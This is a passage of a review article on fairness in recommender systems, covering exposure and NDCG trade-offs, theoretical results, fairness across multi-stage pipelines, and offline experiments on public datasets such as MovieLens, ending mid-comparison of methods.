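# Fairness and performance in industrial recommender systems and on public benchmark datasets

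## How large recommenders work and how fairness is measured in them

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a large collection to show a particular person. The items may be films, songs, products, posts, advertisements or vacancies. They may also be people, as when a recruiter looking for an engineer gets a ranked list of candidates. The system learns what to select from records of behaviour such as ratings, clicks, purchases and job applications. Because people look mostly at the top of a list, the system also divides scarce attention among sellers, creators and candidates. It also gives some users better suggestions than others. Research on fairness in recommender systems examines whether attention and the quality of suggestions are distributed fairly.

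In *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) counted more than sixty papers on the subject in leading conferences and journals over about five years. Much of this work proposes a way to make recommendations fairer and then examines how much performance is lost. Performance means whatever the system's operator optimises, which is ranking accuracy in tests on stored data and engagement or business results in live tests. Most researchers use stored data, usually a public benchmark dataset, which is a fixed, downloadable record of user behaviour such as the film ratings in MovieLens. Such a dataset is quite different from a deployed system, which serves real users with all its models, filters and business rules.

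### One request through a job recommender

When someone opens the jobs page of a professional network, the site has a fraction of a second to choose perhaps twenty of its millions of vacancies. It cannot run its best models on all of them in that time, so it works in stages. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design, using job recommendation at LinkedIn as its example. Meta, Microsoft, Pinterest and Spotify also use variants of this design, according to what they have published.

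The first stage, retrieval, narrows millions of vacancies to hundreds or thousands. A model turns the accountant's profile and every vacancy into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that people and jobs that suit each other end up close together. A fast search then collects the vacancies whose embeddings are closest to hers. In *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained embeddings for LinkedIn's job matching on pairs of a member and a posting, labelled 1 if the member applied and 0 if not. There were sixteen times as many skips or clicks as applications, so they balanced the two kinds of example before training.

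Retrieval has to be quick. Meta's platforms narrow millions of posts and videos to thousands in under 100 milliseconds, and the same step removes anything that is in the wrong language, unavailable in the user's country or against content policy (Meta, 2026). A fairness rule applied at a later stage can only reorder the items that remain, so it cannot bring back a job vacancy removed during retrieval.

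Next come the slower and more accurate models, each of which predicts one outcome. For the accountant these might be the probabilities that she views a vacancy, clicks on it and applies. A weighted sum turns the predictions into a single score:

score = α₁ × P(view) + α₂ × P(click) + α₃ × P(apply)

The weights can change which item ranks first. Suppose a recommender scores two vacancies on clicks and applications alone. The first has a 30% chance of a click and a 2% chance of an application; the second has 20% and 5%. If an application counts five times as much as a click, the second vacancy scores higher, at 0.45 to 0.40. If it counts only twice as much, the first scores higher, at 0.34 to 0.30. Engineers set these weights by trial and error or with an automated search over live results, and they commonly use one set for all users. Hsu and colleagues point out that this can favour the majority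 if groups of users want different things, so a system can be unfair even when each of its models is fair by itself.

Social feeds use the same formula with more terms. The code that X (2026) published in May for its "For You" feed scores posts using fifteen predicted actions. Predicted likes and reposts raise a post's score, while the predicted chances that the reader will block, mute or report the author have negative weights and lower it.

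After scoring, a recommender makes final adjustments to the list, including re-ranking, which changes its order. X, for instance, marks down repeated posts by one author so that nobody fills the feed, then filters out spam and violent material. According to *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on industrial recommenders, operators typically bring in business aims such as diversity, fairness and revenue during re-ranking.

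The accountant wants a good job, and none of the predicted outcomes measures that. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap with the French public employment service. In its model, the value of a vacancy to a job seeker depends on how much she would gain from the job and on her chance of getting it. An application shows only that the expected gain was worth the effort of applying, not how large it was, so a system that ranks by predicted applications will not in general rank by benefit. In practice the difference was modest. In a comparison using data from two randomised field experiments, ranking by applications did far better than the service's existing algorithms and only somewhat worse than a ranking built to approximate the best one for job seekers. This is reassuring about the use of applications in one country's employment service, but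 it is not evidence that ranking by clicks or time spent on a feed would do as well.

### Fair to whom

The accountant on the jobs page is a user: she receives recommendations. User fairness is fairness to people in her position, and in practice it usually means equal quality across groups. If women get vacancies that fit them less well than the ones men get, the system fails this test. (Equal quality is not the only possible standard. Rampisela (2026), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, cites the argument that subscribers who pay should get better recommendations than those who do not.)

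Provider fairness is fairness to those whom the system recommends or whose items it recommends. On the jobs page, the providers are employers. When a recruiter searches the same network for an accountant, the recruiter is the user and our accountant is a provider, competing with other accountants for a place near the top of the list. The same person can therefore be a user or a provider, and a system that treats her well when she looks for jobs may treat her badly as a candidate. Hsu and colleagues, for example, consider only fairness to users.

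Group fairness compares groups, such as women with men or small sellers with large ones, while individual fairness requires the system to treat similar individuals similarly. In *Fairness in Recommendation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) use hiring to explain why neither implies the other. Two groups of candidates can have the same average outcome even though two near-identical candidates within one group fare very differently. It is also possible for everyone within each group to fare alike while one group does much better than the other.

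Individual fairness is harder to measure than group fairness because it requires deciding which individuals are similar. Rampisela observes that most measures in use leave out similarity and only record how unequal the results are across all individuals. When such a measure is based on attention alone, a list counts as unfair if a strong candidate gets more attention than a weak one.

A recommender can be required to be fair in every list or only over many lists taken together. The first standard may be impossible to meet, because only one candidate can be first in any list. Wang and colleagues find that most studies use the second, looser standard, known as amortized fairness.

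### Exposure, NDCG and the trade-off curve

Provider fairness needs a unit, and the usual one is exposure: the attention that an item or person can expect from its positions in the lists shown. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, gave the definition that most later work follows. Each position j has a weight v(j), the fraction of users who look at that position. If the system sometimes varies the order, an item's exposure is

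exposure(i) = Σⱼ P(i stands at position j) × v(j)

and a group's exposure comes from adding or averaging over its members. The common choice of weight is v(j) = 1/log₂(j + 1), which gives 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39 for the first five positions. This curve is a convention that researchers took over from the evaluation of search engines. Singh and Joachims note that an operator could put in measured values instead, but the logarithm has stuck: *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) still uses it, and adds up a provider's exposure over all of its items in all users' lists.

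Small differences in score can become large differences in exposure. In Singh and Joachims's example, an employer sees six applicants with relevance scores from 0.81 to 0.76, and the three men score just above the three women. Ranking the applicants by relevance gives the men 64.5% of the exposure and the women 35.5%.

The standard measure of how good a ranking is for the user is NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which can be used to measure the loss in quality when the ranking is changed. It is the sum of each item's relevance multiplied by the weight of its position, divided by the same sum for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. NDCG@k includes only the first k positions.

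A list of five items is enough to see the two measures pull against each other. Group A's items have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and group B's have 0.6 and 0.5. Sorting by score gives the order AAABB. B's items then get position weights of 0.43 and 0.39 out of a total of 2.95, or 27.7% of the exposure, and NDCG is 1. Now alternate the groups, ABABA. B's share rises to 36.0% and NDCG falls to 0.981. Here are some of the other possible orders, with each group's better items kept ahead of its weaker ones:

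| Order | B's share of exposure | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| AAABB | 27.7% | 1.000 |
| AABAB | 30.1% | 0.997 |
| ABABA | 36.0% | 0.981 |
| ABBAA | 38.4% | 0.972 |
| BAABA | 48.5% | 0.931 |

These points trace a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, which shows the best performance attainable at each level of fairness. A system below the curve could improve its fairness or its accuracy without reducing the other. The curve gets steeper as B gains exposure. Moving from AAABB to AABAB lowers NDCG by about 0.0013 for each percentage point of exposure that B gains, and moving from AABAB to ABABA lowers it by twice as much per point.

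How far along the curve the system should go depends on the definition of fairness, and two common definitions disagree here. If every item deserves equal exposure on average, B should get 40%, since it has two of the five items. If exposure should be proportional to relevance, B should get 31.4%, its share of the total score. The order ABABA gives B a share between these two, so it meets neither standard. No single order gives B exactly 40%, but a system can do so by showing ABBAA to about 84% of visitors and BAABA to the rest, with an average NDCG of 0.965. Singh and Joachims's method finds such mixtures with linear programming. ABABA is also open to objection under individual fairness, because it ranks an item with a score of 0.6 above one with 0.8.

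The accuracy lost to a fairness rule also depends on the data. When Singh and Joachims required equal exposure for the men and women in their list of applicants, the unnormalized version of the accuracy score fell from 3.8193 to 3.8031, a loss of 0.4%. If the women's relevance had been close to zero, the same rule would have produced the same mixture of orders but a large loss. A loss measured for a given rule on one set of scores therefore need not hold on another.

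A more basic problem with the figure of 0.981 is that it treats the model's scores as the true relevance of the items. It therefore measures how far the new order departs from the model's ranking, not how users will respond. The model may underrate B's items because few people have ever seen them, in which case ABABA could be the better list. If most visitors take the first item and leave, the new order will make no difference, since both orders start with the same item. Or a weak second item might put people off the whole page, and the real loss would be larger than 2%.

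### Offline evaluation and the A/B test

Researchers without a platform of their own use offline evaluation, which judges relevance by recorded behaviour instead of the model's predictions. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which more than 70% of published recommender studies rely on this method. The researcher downloads a dataset of past interactions and often removes users and items with very few of them. The researcher then hides part of what remains, say 20%, trains the model on the rest, and has it produce a ranked list for each user. An item counts as relevant if it appears among that user's hidden interactions. The researcher computes NDCG and one or more fairness measures from these lists, then repeats the process with the fairness method switched on and reports the difference in NDCG as the loss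 in ranking quality.

Anyone can repeat such an offline test, and it puts no real user at risk. It measures how well a system recovers people's past choices from items that an earlier system showed them or that they found by searching. This relies on the unstated assumption that these choices reflect preferences. One consequence, described by Rampisela, is that items without a recorded interaction usually count as irrelevant, although the user may never have come across them. This matters especially for fairness because a rule in favour of neglected providers promotes items that few people have had the chance to click on. An offline test may therefore show a loss in performance for a change that users would have welcomed. It also does not measure how people respond to the changed lists or what the system then learns from those responses.

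Operators can also run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the changed system while the rest keep the old one, and compare how the two groups behave. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in such a test, a new ranking model for LinkedIn's feed produced 2.10% more time spent and 3.52% more likes, comments or reshares than the old model. A/B tests measure effects on actual behaviour with the whole system running, including retrieval and filters. An operator can test a fairness rule in the same way, as LinkedIn has done in its search tool for finding job candidates.

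An A/B test still measures only what the operator chooses to count. Time spent and job applications, for example, are not the same as benefit, and an average over all users does not show whether one group lost while another gained. Despite its reputation as the "gold standard", an A/B test can also favor the worse of two algorithms more often than an offline comparison does, as Konishi (2026) shows in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*. An A/B test uses separate sets of users, which bring separate random errors, whereas two algorithms compared on the same stored data tend to share errors that partly cancel out. Konishi proposes building the same kind of correlation into the live test. This result concerns random error, so it does not help if the stored data come from different people, or a different kind of system, than the one in question.

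Most of what researchers know about how much fairness methods reduce performance comes from offline tests, though the stakes for society are mostly in deployed systems. Even companies that can run both offline and live tests find it hard to relate the results. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, call this a critical challenge, and they needed a large live experiment at the German online retailer OTTO to find out which offline measures tracked clicks and sales there. That experiment concerned ordinary accuracy in the company's own shop. Fairness results have to generalize further, from a dataset of film ratings to a multi-stage system that ranks vacancies or people. Does the performance loss measured on a public dataset predict the loss in a deployed system?

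## Theory: when fairness costs accuracy and when it does not

Mathematics can answer part of that question before anyone runs an experiment. Most fairness methods for rankings solve some version of one problem: among the rankings that give every group a minimum amount of exposure, find the one with the highest total relevance. (The minimum can also concern the quality of what each group of users receives.) Singh and Joachims write it as a linear program. Let P(i, j) be the probability that item i stands at position j, u(i) the item's relevance and v(j) the weight of the position. The task is to

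maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ u(i) × P(i, j) × v(j)

on the condition that each item's probabilities add up to 1, each position's probabilities add up to 1, and every group G gets an exposure of at least c(G).

A fairness condition can only remove rankings from the set a recommender chooses from, so the best ranking that meets the condition cannot score higher, on the same measure, than the best ranking overall. It scores lower if the condition is binding, meaning that it rules out every ranking with the top score. This holds for any data and any definition of fairness.

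The program also explains why the trade-off curve for the list of five items became steeper. An operator can show one order to half of the visitors and another to the rest, which gives the average of the two orders' exposure and relevance. The best attainable curve therefore never falls below a straight line between any two of its points, and each further step towards fair exposure loses at least as much relevance as the previous step of the same size.

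A fairness constraint does not reduce accuracy when the most accurate ranking already satisfies it. Singh and Joachims came close to this case with a sample of news articles from two sources. The ordinary ranking already gave the sources exposure nearly in proportion to their relevance, so requiring proportional exposure had very little effect on accuracy. Requiring equal average exposure reduced accuracy more.

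The proof also compares the best possible ranking with the best possible fair one, and few real systems produce the best possible ranking. According to *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessment, a loss of accuracy is inevitable when the most accurate model makes larger errors for one group and nobody can reduce them. Equalising the errors then requires worse predictions for everyone else, with no gain to that group, which is known as levelling down. But the paper also cites cases in which researchers improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or correcting for bias in the data they had.

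### Diverse tastes and "free" fairness

A fairness rule also reduces accuracy only slightly if different users want different items. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) studies a platform that recommends one item to each user. It measures a user's outcome as a fraction of what her favourite item would give her, and an item's outcome as a fraction of what it would get if the platform recommended it to everybody. The fairness rule requires the worst-off item's outcome to be at least a fraction γ of the highest outcome that the platform could guarantee to every item.

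If all users value one item at 0.9 and another at 0.1, the strictest fairness rule (γ = 1) gives each item half of the recommendations, and users get 56% of the value they could have had. If half of the users instead have the opposite taste, the platform can give everyone their favourite. Each item then gets 90% of its maximum, and users lose nothing under the strictest rule. Greenwood and colleagues call this "free" fairness. They prove that, with two types of user whose preferences are exactly opposed, the worst-off user loses less from fairness as the two types become more equal in number.

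They also prove that a fairness rule can be particularly harmful to new users, whose tastes the platform has to guess. Suppose there are three items. Two users in five value them at 1, 0.1 and 0.05, and another two in five at 0.05, 0.1 and 1. The last fifth are new, so the platform assigns them the average: 0.525, 0.1 and 0.525. Without a fairness rule, a new user sees one of the two popular items and on average gets about half of what her favourite would give her. Under the strictest rule, somebody has to see the middle item. The program always shows it to the new users, because a popular item appears to gain less from them than from its known fans. New users then get 10% of their maximum, while known users get 68%. If the platform knew everyone's tastes, all users would get 56%, so under the rule known users benefit from the platform's guess at the expense of new ones.

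Greenwood and colleagues then built a prototype that recommends computer science preprints to researchers, judging relevance by how similar a paper's text is to the researcher's earlier papers. In samples of 200 papers and 500 researchers, the worst-off user lost fairly little until γ reached about 0.9, after which the loss rose steeply. The loss was larger among researchers with similar interests, as the theory predicts. The harm to newcomers did not appear, because researchers whose history the team had hidden already did so badly without the rule that, on average, the rule made the problem no worse.

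Few platforms show a single item, though. In *Equity by Design?* (February 2026), Seputis, Timans and Verma repeated the exercise with lists of one, five and ten items, using MovieLens, Amazon reviews and a simulated market. With one item per user, average relevance hardly changed as the guarantee to providers became stricter, but with ten items the strictest guarantee lowered it by 15–25%. Their explanation is that almost every item is close to some user's top choice, so it is easy to place once. Further slots have to hold items that suit the user less and less, and the loss adds up over the list.

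If Seputis and colleagues used the whole MovieLens dataset for their single-item run, fairness did not reduce accuracy there because the constraint had no effect, whatever the users' tastes. The dataset contains 943 users and 1,680 films, so one recommendation per user cannot reach every film. The highest minimum that can be guaranteed to every film is therefore zero, and so is any fraction of it. They also assume that people pay equal attention to all ten places in a ranked list, which they do not. Still, their results are a good reason not to expect fairness without a loss of accuracy on a jobs page with twenty vacancies.

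The same experiments included groups of users that are harder to serve, such as people with a particular taste in films. Maximising average relevance, or the relevance for the worst-off individual, left disadvantaged groups with 20–40% less relevance than advantaged ones. Seputis and colleagues also tried conditional value at risk, an objective that minimises the average loss among the worst-off groups. It narrowed the differences between groups without much loss to the other groups, even with a guarantee to providers in force, so user fairness and provider fairness need not conflict, at least in these data.

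### Wrong scores and incomplete goals

A binding constraint always lowers the measured objective, but it can raise the true one if the measurements are wrong. In the list of five items, alternating the groups (ABABA) lowered NDCG to 0.981. Suppose the model scores every B item 30% below its true value. The true values of B's items are then 0.86 and 0.71 instead of 0.6 and 0.5. They fall between A's 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so ABABA is the best possible order. AAABB, the best order by the model's scores, has a true NDCG of 0.992. An evaluation based on those scores would show a 2% loss from switching to ABABA, although the switch produces a small gain.

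*Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) analyses this kind of error, where every observed score in one group is the true value multiplied by the same factor below 1. The order within each group is still right, but the groups are interleaved wrongly. The paper proves that some set of minimum numbers of B items in the top one, top two, top three and so on always restores the best order, however large the bias. The right minimums depend on the true values, which nobody knows.

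Their second result avoids this by assuming that the true values in both groups come from the same distribution. The best ranking then contains, on average, each group in proportion to its size. If that distribution is uniform, requiring these proportions at every point in the list recovers nearly all the lost value in long lists, and the operator does not need to know the size of the bias.

An operator cannot check that assumption with the scores that are under suspicion. If the scores are accurate and the groups do differ, the same rule lowers true relevance. Celis and colleagues tested this with results from the 2009 entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology, where men averaged 30.8 points and women 21.2. They treated the scores as the truth, simulated an employer who marks women down by a half or three quarters, and ranked the best 100 of 1,000 candidates. With this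 bias, requiring a minimum share of women on the list, up to their share of the pool, raised its true quality. Without bias, the minimums reduced quality only slightly unless they were very strict.

Biased data can distort both a model and its evaluation. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) cites work by Wick and colleagues, who argue that the conflict between fairness and accuracy is false when the test data have the same bias as the training data. They simulated fair labels for the test set and found that fairness and accuracy then rose together. Recommenders have a very similar problem, because clicks collected under an old ranking are used both to train the model and as the correct answers in the offline test.

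Accurate relevance scores can also omit something the operator cares about, such as stock. If a marketplace sends a hundred buyers to a single second-hand coat, only one of them can buy it. When Seputis and colleagues simulated purchases with limited supply, moderate guarantees to providers often increased the share of items sold, although they lowered relevance. The total value of sales also rose in some simulations, but this is weak evidence because the simulation assumed that less popular items were worth more. Today's relevance scores also omit the loss of sellers who leave for lack of buyers, which takes longer to appear.

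### Fair components in an unfair system

All of these results treat the recommender as one model with one score per item. A deployed system combines several models, and the combination can be unfair even if each model is fair. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, first studied this problem in general, with online advertising as their main example. Suppose an employer and a seller of household goods compete for one advertising slot. Two people are equally qualified for the job, and the employer bids for each with a probability of 0.5. The seller bids for the first person with a probability of 0.6 and for the second with a probability of 0.2, because the first buys more household goods, and it outbids the employer whenever both bid. The first person then sees the job advertisement with a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the second with a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40,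 although each advertiser treats both people fairly by the standards of its own task.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that no rule for settling such ties avoids the problem in every case. Their remedy is to pick an advertiser at random first and then let that advertiser decide whether to bid. With a fair coin, both people see the job advertisement with a probability of 0.25, but the slot stays empty more often (for the first person, 45% of the time instead of 20%). They also show that unfair components can form a fair system. An auditor who tests the components separately can therefore approve an unfair system or reject a fair one.

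*Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues at Google, 2019) found the same problem in rankings that multiply the predictions of several models. For example, a site might rank four books by the probability of a click times the expected rating. The two books by white authors score 0.3 × 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.3, and the two by non-white authors score 0.4 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.4. Either model alone would put one book from each group in the top two. But the products are 0.06 for both books by white authors and 0.04 for the other two, so the combined ranking puts the books by white authors first and second.

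Fairness in the individual models carries over to their combined score if, for instance, the logarithms of the models' scores have symmetric distributions with the same median in both groups, and the sums of those logarithms are also symmetric. In simulated data where two models' scores were independent, correcting both models removed almost the whole gap in exposure. Where the scores were negatively correlated within one group, about half of the gap remained.

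Wang, Thain and colleagues then examined a large production recommender with three components, one predicting clicks and two predicting satisfaction. They took pairs of items from different groups and measured how often the system ranked the item with the better outcome higher. It did so 74% of the time when that item came from one group and 59% when it came from the other, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Correcting a single component offline left a gap of 7 to 13 points, and correcting all three left about 2. One correction narrowed the gap partly by lowering accuracy for the better-off group, from 74% to 65%, while another raised accuracy for the worse-off group to 76% without changing it for the better-off group. Retraining all three models with a penalty for unfairness reduced the gap to 1.3 points. Making each component fair therefore worked fairly well in the one deployed system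 they tested, although it had failed to make the whole system fair in the constructed examples.

### Groups that value outcomes differently

Using one set of weights for all users, which Hsu and colleagues criticise, can be unfair even when every prediction is exact. Suppose two vacancies reach the last stage. Vacancy X has a click probability of 0.30 and an application probability of 0.05. For vacancy Y, these are 0.15 and 0.12. One group of users, the browsers, values a click and an application equally. The other group, the applicants, values an application four times as much as a click.

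| Vacancy shown | Value to browsers (1:1) | Value to applicants (1:4) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.27 | 0.63 |

If the operator sets the weights at 1:1 for everyone, the system shows X to both groups, and applicants get 0.50 instead of the 0.63 that Y would give them. With weights of 1:4, the system shows Y to both groups, and browsers get 0.27 instead of the 0.35 that X would give them. Any other single pair of weights also selects X or Y, so one group always gets less than it could. An operator who maximises the average value will choose X if applicants make up less than 38% of users.

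Fairness and total performance do not conflict here. If applicants are a fifth of the users, showing each group its preferred vacancy yields an average of 0.41, compared with 0.38 for showing X to everyone. The loss comes from using one set of weights for all users, which operators do because weights that differ by demographic group could count as unequal treatment.

Hsu and colleagues put an upper limit on the resulting gap in value between two people who look identical to the platform but belong to different groups. Let α be the common weight for an outcome such as a click, a₁ and a₂ the two groups' own weights, f the predicted probability, and Y the actual outcome (1 or 0). The expected gap is at most the average, summed over outcomes, of

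|a₁ − a₂| × |Y − f| + |α − a₂| × f + |α − a₁| × f

The first term is prediction error multiplied by how much the groups disagree about the outcome's importance. Better models reduce this term, and most work on fairness deals only with it. The other two terms measure how far the common weight is from each group's own weight. Better models cannot remove these terms, and no α can make both zero while the groups disagree.

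In the example with weights of 1:1, the groups differ only in how they weight applications. When the probabilities are exact, errors cancel out on average, so the first term adds nothing to the gap. The browsers' term is zero and the applicants' term is |1 − 4| × 0.05 = 0.15, which is the difference between 0.50 and 0.35. The gap favours the applicants even though they got the wrong vacancy, because their weights of 1:4 give every vacancy a higher value. It is more informative to compare each group's result with the best vacancy available to it. Applicants get 79% of the value they could have had, while browsers get all of it.

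Different weights for each group would solve the problem only if both vacancies reached the last stage. Hsu and colleagues point out that retrieval models often aim at a single outcome, such as clicks. Such a model might keep X and drop Y, and then no later model or weight can help the applicants. They state as a theorem that if retrieval finds better items for people with features typical of one group than for people with features common to both groups, a gap in value remains even when every later stage is perfect.

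The paper's argument is sound, but the size it gives for the gap is not. The paper measures retrieval quality by an unweighted sum of outcomes, which ranks vacancy X (0.35) above vacancy Y (0.27). Y is the better vacancy for applicants, so people with "worse" retrieval can be better off. The theorem needs a measure of retrieval that uses the users' own weights.

It is also unclear how often groups differ in this way. Hsu and colleagues simulated the groups' preferences, using MovieLens, two shopping datasets and synthetic data, and did not measure such differences among LinkedIn's members. Their framework assumes that people with the same features are equally likely to click and apply whatever their group, and differ only in what those actions are worth to them. An operator could not detect that difference from click records alone and would need evidence closer to the final goal, such as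 confirmed hires.

The difference in weights alone does not determine the loss. If vacancy Y had an application probability of 0.08 instead of 0.12, it would be worth 0.47 to applicants, less than the 0.50 they get from X. Both groups would then prefer X, and neither would lose anything under the common weights. Theory can establish that a loss is possible and which group would bear it under stated conditions, but not how large it would be in a particular system, because that depends on the items available, the errors in the scores and the spread of tastes. Greenwood and colleagues similarly hold that general statements about how a provider-fairness rule affects users are impossible outside a specific context.

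## Experiments on public datasets

Researchers mostly estimate the loss with offline tests. Zhang, Fang and Sun (2027) did so in *Aligning Performance with Contribution*, using two MovieLens datasets and a set of Amazon reviews of office products.

### The standard experiment

MovieLens-100K, the smallest of the three datasets, contains 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. Zhang and colleagues counted a film as liked if the user rated it 4 or 5, and removed users with fewer than ten interactions. For each remaining user, they set aside one liked film for the final test and another for choosing the model's settings (validation). They trained the model on the rest.

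In the test, the model ranks the hidden film against 99 films that the user has no record of liking. The user's NDCG is 1 if the hidden film comes first, 0.63 if it comes second and 0 if it falls below tenth place. The accuracy score is the average NDCG over all users.

Zhang and colleagues use an unusual definition of fairness, in which users who contribute more to the model's training should get recommendations at least as good as those of users who contribute less, and users with similar contributions should get recommendations of similar quality. They estimate each user's contribution from the number of interactions and two signals recorded during training. Two weights set how strongly the training enforces these two requirements. The researchers tried all 100 combinations of ten values for each weight and plotted accuracy against fairness. The outer edge of the plotted points is the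 measured trade-off curve. It shows the best results this method achieved with this model, which may be well short of the best attainable.

Other researchers make different choices at almost every step. Many split the data at random, so the model may learn from ratings that a user gave after the ones it has to predict. Splitting by date is closer to real use but leaves fewer people to test. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) splits by date and also requires some history and profile information from every user. This left 620 of about 6,000 users in the larger MovieLens-1M for the test, and 523 of 321,000 people in a dataset of job applications.

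### Before, during and after training

A fairness method can change the data, the model's training or the finished recommendation lists. In *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022) collected fifteen published methods for user fairness and got eight of them working. They ran all eight under the same protocol on MovieLens-1M and on the listening records of 268 Last.fm users.

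One of the eight methods pre-processes the data by randomly discarding interactions until each gender has the same amount of training data, then trains an ordinary model on the rest. On MovieLens, with a simple model that recommends films similar to those a user already liked, this cut the NDCG gap between men and women from 0.038 to 0.030, while overall NDCG fell from 0.140 to 0.134.

In-processing methods change how a model is trained. Zhang and colleagues' method does this, as does an older one that adds a penalty when the predicted ratings depend on the user's gender. In Boratto and colleagues' test, the penalty raised the average prediction error by less than 1%. These methods normally require retraining the model for each new level of fairness, but *Post-Training Fairness Control* (2026) proposes a way to offer five levels from one training run.

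Post-processing changes a model's recommendation lists without changing the model. A re-ranking method from 2021 picks each user's final ten items from a longer list. It maximises the total predicted score while keeping the difference in average NDCG between two groups of users below a limit. On MovieLens, it narrowed the gender gap from 0.016 to 0.013 for one model, with no measurable change in accuracy. LinkedIn's live rule for candidate search also re-ranks results.

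Boratto and colleagues found that the eight methods usually changed accuracy little. But unfairness often changed little too, and only a minority of the methods reduced it substantially. A small loss of accuracy is less impressive when the method has hardly altered the recommendations.

### Measured losses

Zhang and colleagues tried 100 settings on MovieLens-100K with a neural network called DeepFM. NDCG was highest (0.3444) when the fairness weights were close to zero, and roughly 5–10% lower when the weights were high.

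These percentages are imprecise. The same network without any fairness method averaged 0.3355 over five runs, with a spread of 0.0233, or 7%. The highest of 100 noisy results is also likely to be high partly by chance, so measuring the loss from that result probably exaggerates it. Measured from the average without a fairness method, the loss at high weights is about 2–8%. The curve probably slopes downwards, as theory predicts, but the experiment gives only a rough estimate of the slope.

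On the larger MovieLens-1M, the loss depended on the model. NDCG fell by only 0.4% with NCF and 1.0% with DeepFM, but by 15% with DCN, though the ordinary version of DCN varied by about 20% between runs. The fairness gain with DeepFM was also tiny, with the score for matching quality to contribution rising from 0.736 to 0.737.

*Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* reports a clearer loss of performance when provider exposure is made fairer. Its method freezes a trained recommender and trains a small additional network that adjusts each score and aims to spread exposure evenly among providers. The providers are brands in two Amazon datasets and breweries in RateBeer, a beer review dataset. The Gini index in the table measures inequality of exposure. It is 0 when all providers get equal exposure and approaches 1 when one provider gets all of it.

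| Dataset | Providers | NDCG before and after | Loss | Gini before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | 196 | 0.1000 → 0.0943 | 5.7% | 0.726 → 0.628 |
| Amazon Movies & TV | 77 | 0.1137 → 0.1066 | 6.2% | 0.773 → 0.640 |
| RateBeer | 1,645 | 0.4952 → 0.4284 | 13.5% | 0.942 → 0.847 |

The paper's abstract describes this as "negligible accuracy loss". That is hard to accept for RateBeer, and even a 6% loss is larger than many of the improvements that researchers publish new models for. The method did lose less accuracy than the eight rival fairness methods, and that claim is better supported.

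User fairness can also improve because recommendations get worse overall. *Less Data, More Questions* (Bufi, Paparella et al., 2025) examined what happens when a recommender keeps fewer records per person, as privacy law may require. With a single randomly chosen interaction per person in Ambar, a music dataset, one model's quality gap between user groups shrank by 92%, but its accuracy fell by 97%. The gap shrank because hardly anyone got a useful recommendation, which is an extreme form of levelling down.

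When fewer records were removed, the results depended on which ones were kept. Keeping each person's seven favourite items reduced accuracy by 17% and the user gap by 40%, and spread exposure slightly more evenly across item categories. Keeping the seven most widely rated items instead reduced the user gap by 13% but made exposure 32% more uneven. Improving user fairness can therefore reduce provider fairness, although it did not in the simulations with conditional value at risk described earlier.

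### The same method on other data

In *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rahmani, Naghiaei and colleagues (2022) tested the 2021 re-ranking method on eight datasets, with six models and two ways of grouping users. The original method assumed access to the test set's relevance judgements when it re-ranked the lists. A live system has only predictions, so Rahmani and colleagues used those instead.

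On average over the 96 cases, the gap between user groups shrank by 41.7% and overall NDCG rose by 4.4%, but some users got worse recommendations. One grouping compared the most active 5% of users with everyone else. For one model on Epinions, a dataset of product opinions, the active users' NDCG fell by 39%, from 0.0801 to 0.0488, while the other users' NDCG rose by 8%. Overall NDCG still rose by 4% because the other users made up 95% of the total.

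Whether this was an improvement depends on the definition of fairness. By the re-ranker's standard, it was a clear success because the gap shrank by 92%. Zhang and colleagues hold that active users contribute more and should not do worse than the rest, so by their standard the original gap was at least partly justified.

The result did not carry over to Last.fm, where the same method, model and grouping changed nothing. When Rahmani and colleagues instead grouped users by how many popular artists they listened to, the gap fell by 97% and accuracy by 4%. The method's apparent effect on a single dataset can therefore depend heavily on which users count as disadvantaged.

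The re-ranker narrowed the gap more on datasets where users had more interactions, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.84 for the two groupings. This relation might help predict results elsewhere, but it rests on eight small datasets with between 15 and 105 interactions per user, and it concerns the gain in fairness, not the loss in performance.

A year later, Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Fairness Benchmark in Recommendation*, looked for methods that reduced unfairness whatever the dataset and grouping. Under a common protocol, they judged only one to be consistent, again the re-ranker from 2021. However, in their 2022 experiment it had widened the gap between age groups on Last.fm with all four models they tried. Another method, meant to balance the influence of men and women on each recommendation, turned an advantage for one gender into an advantage for the other on Last.fm.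 Boratto and colleagues also applied two of the methods to models they were not designed for, and neither worked reliably.

More recent experiments show the same dependence on the model. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with AFRL, which tries to remove sensitive information such as gender from the numbers that represent each user. The table gives the share of NDCG that AFRL lost compared with the ordinary model.

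| Dataset | NCF | DCN | DeepFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 58% | 23% | 4% |
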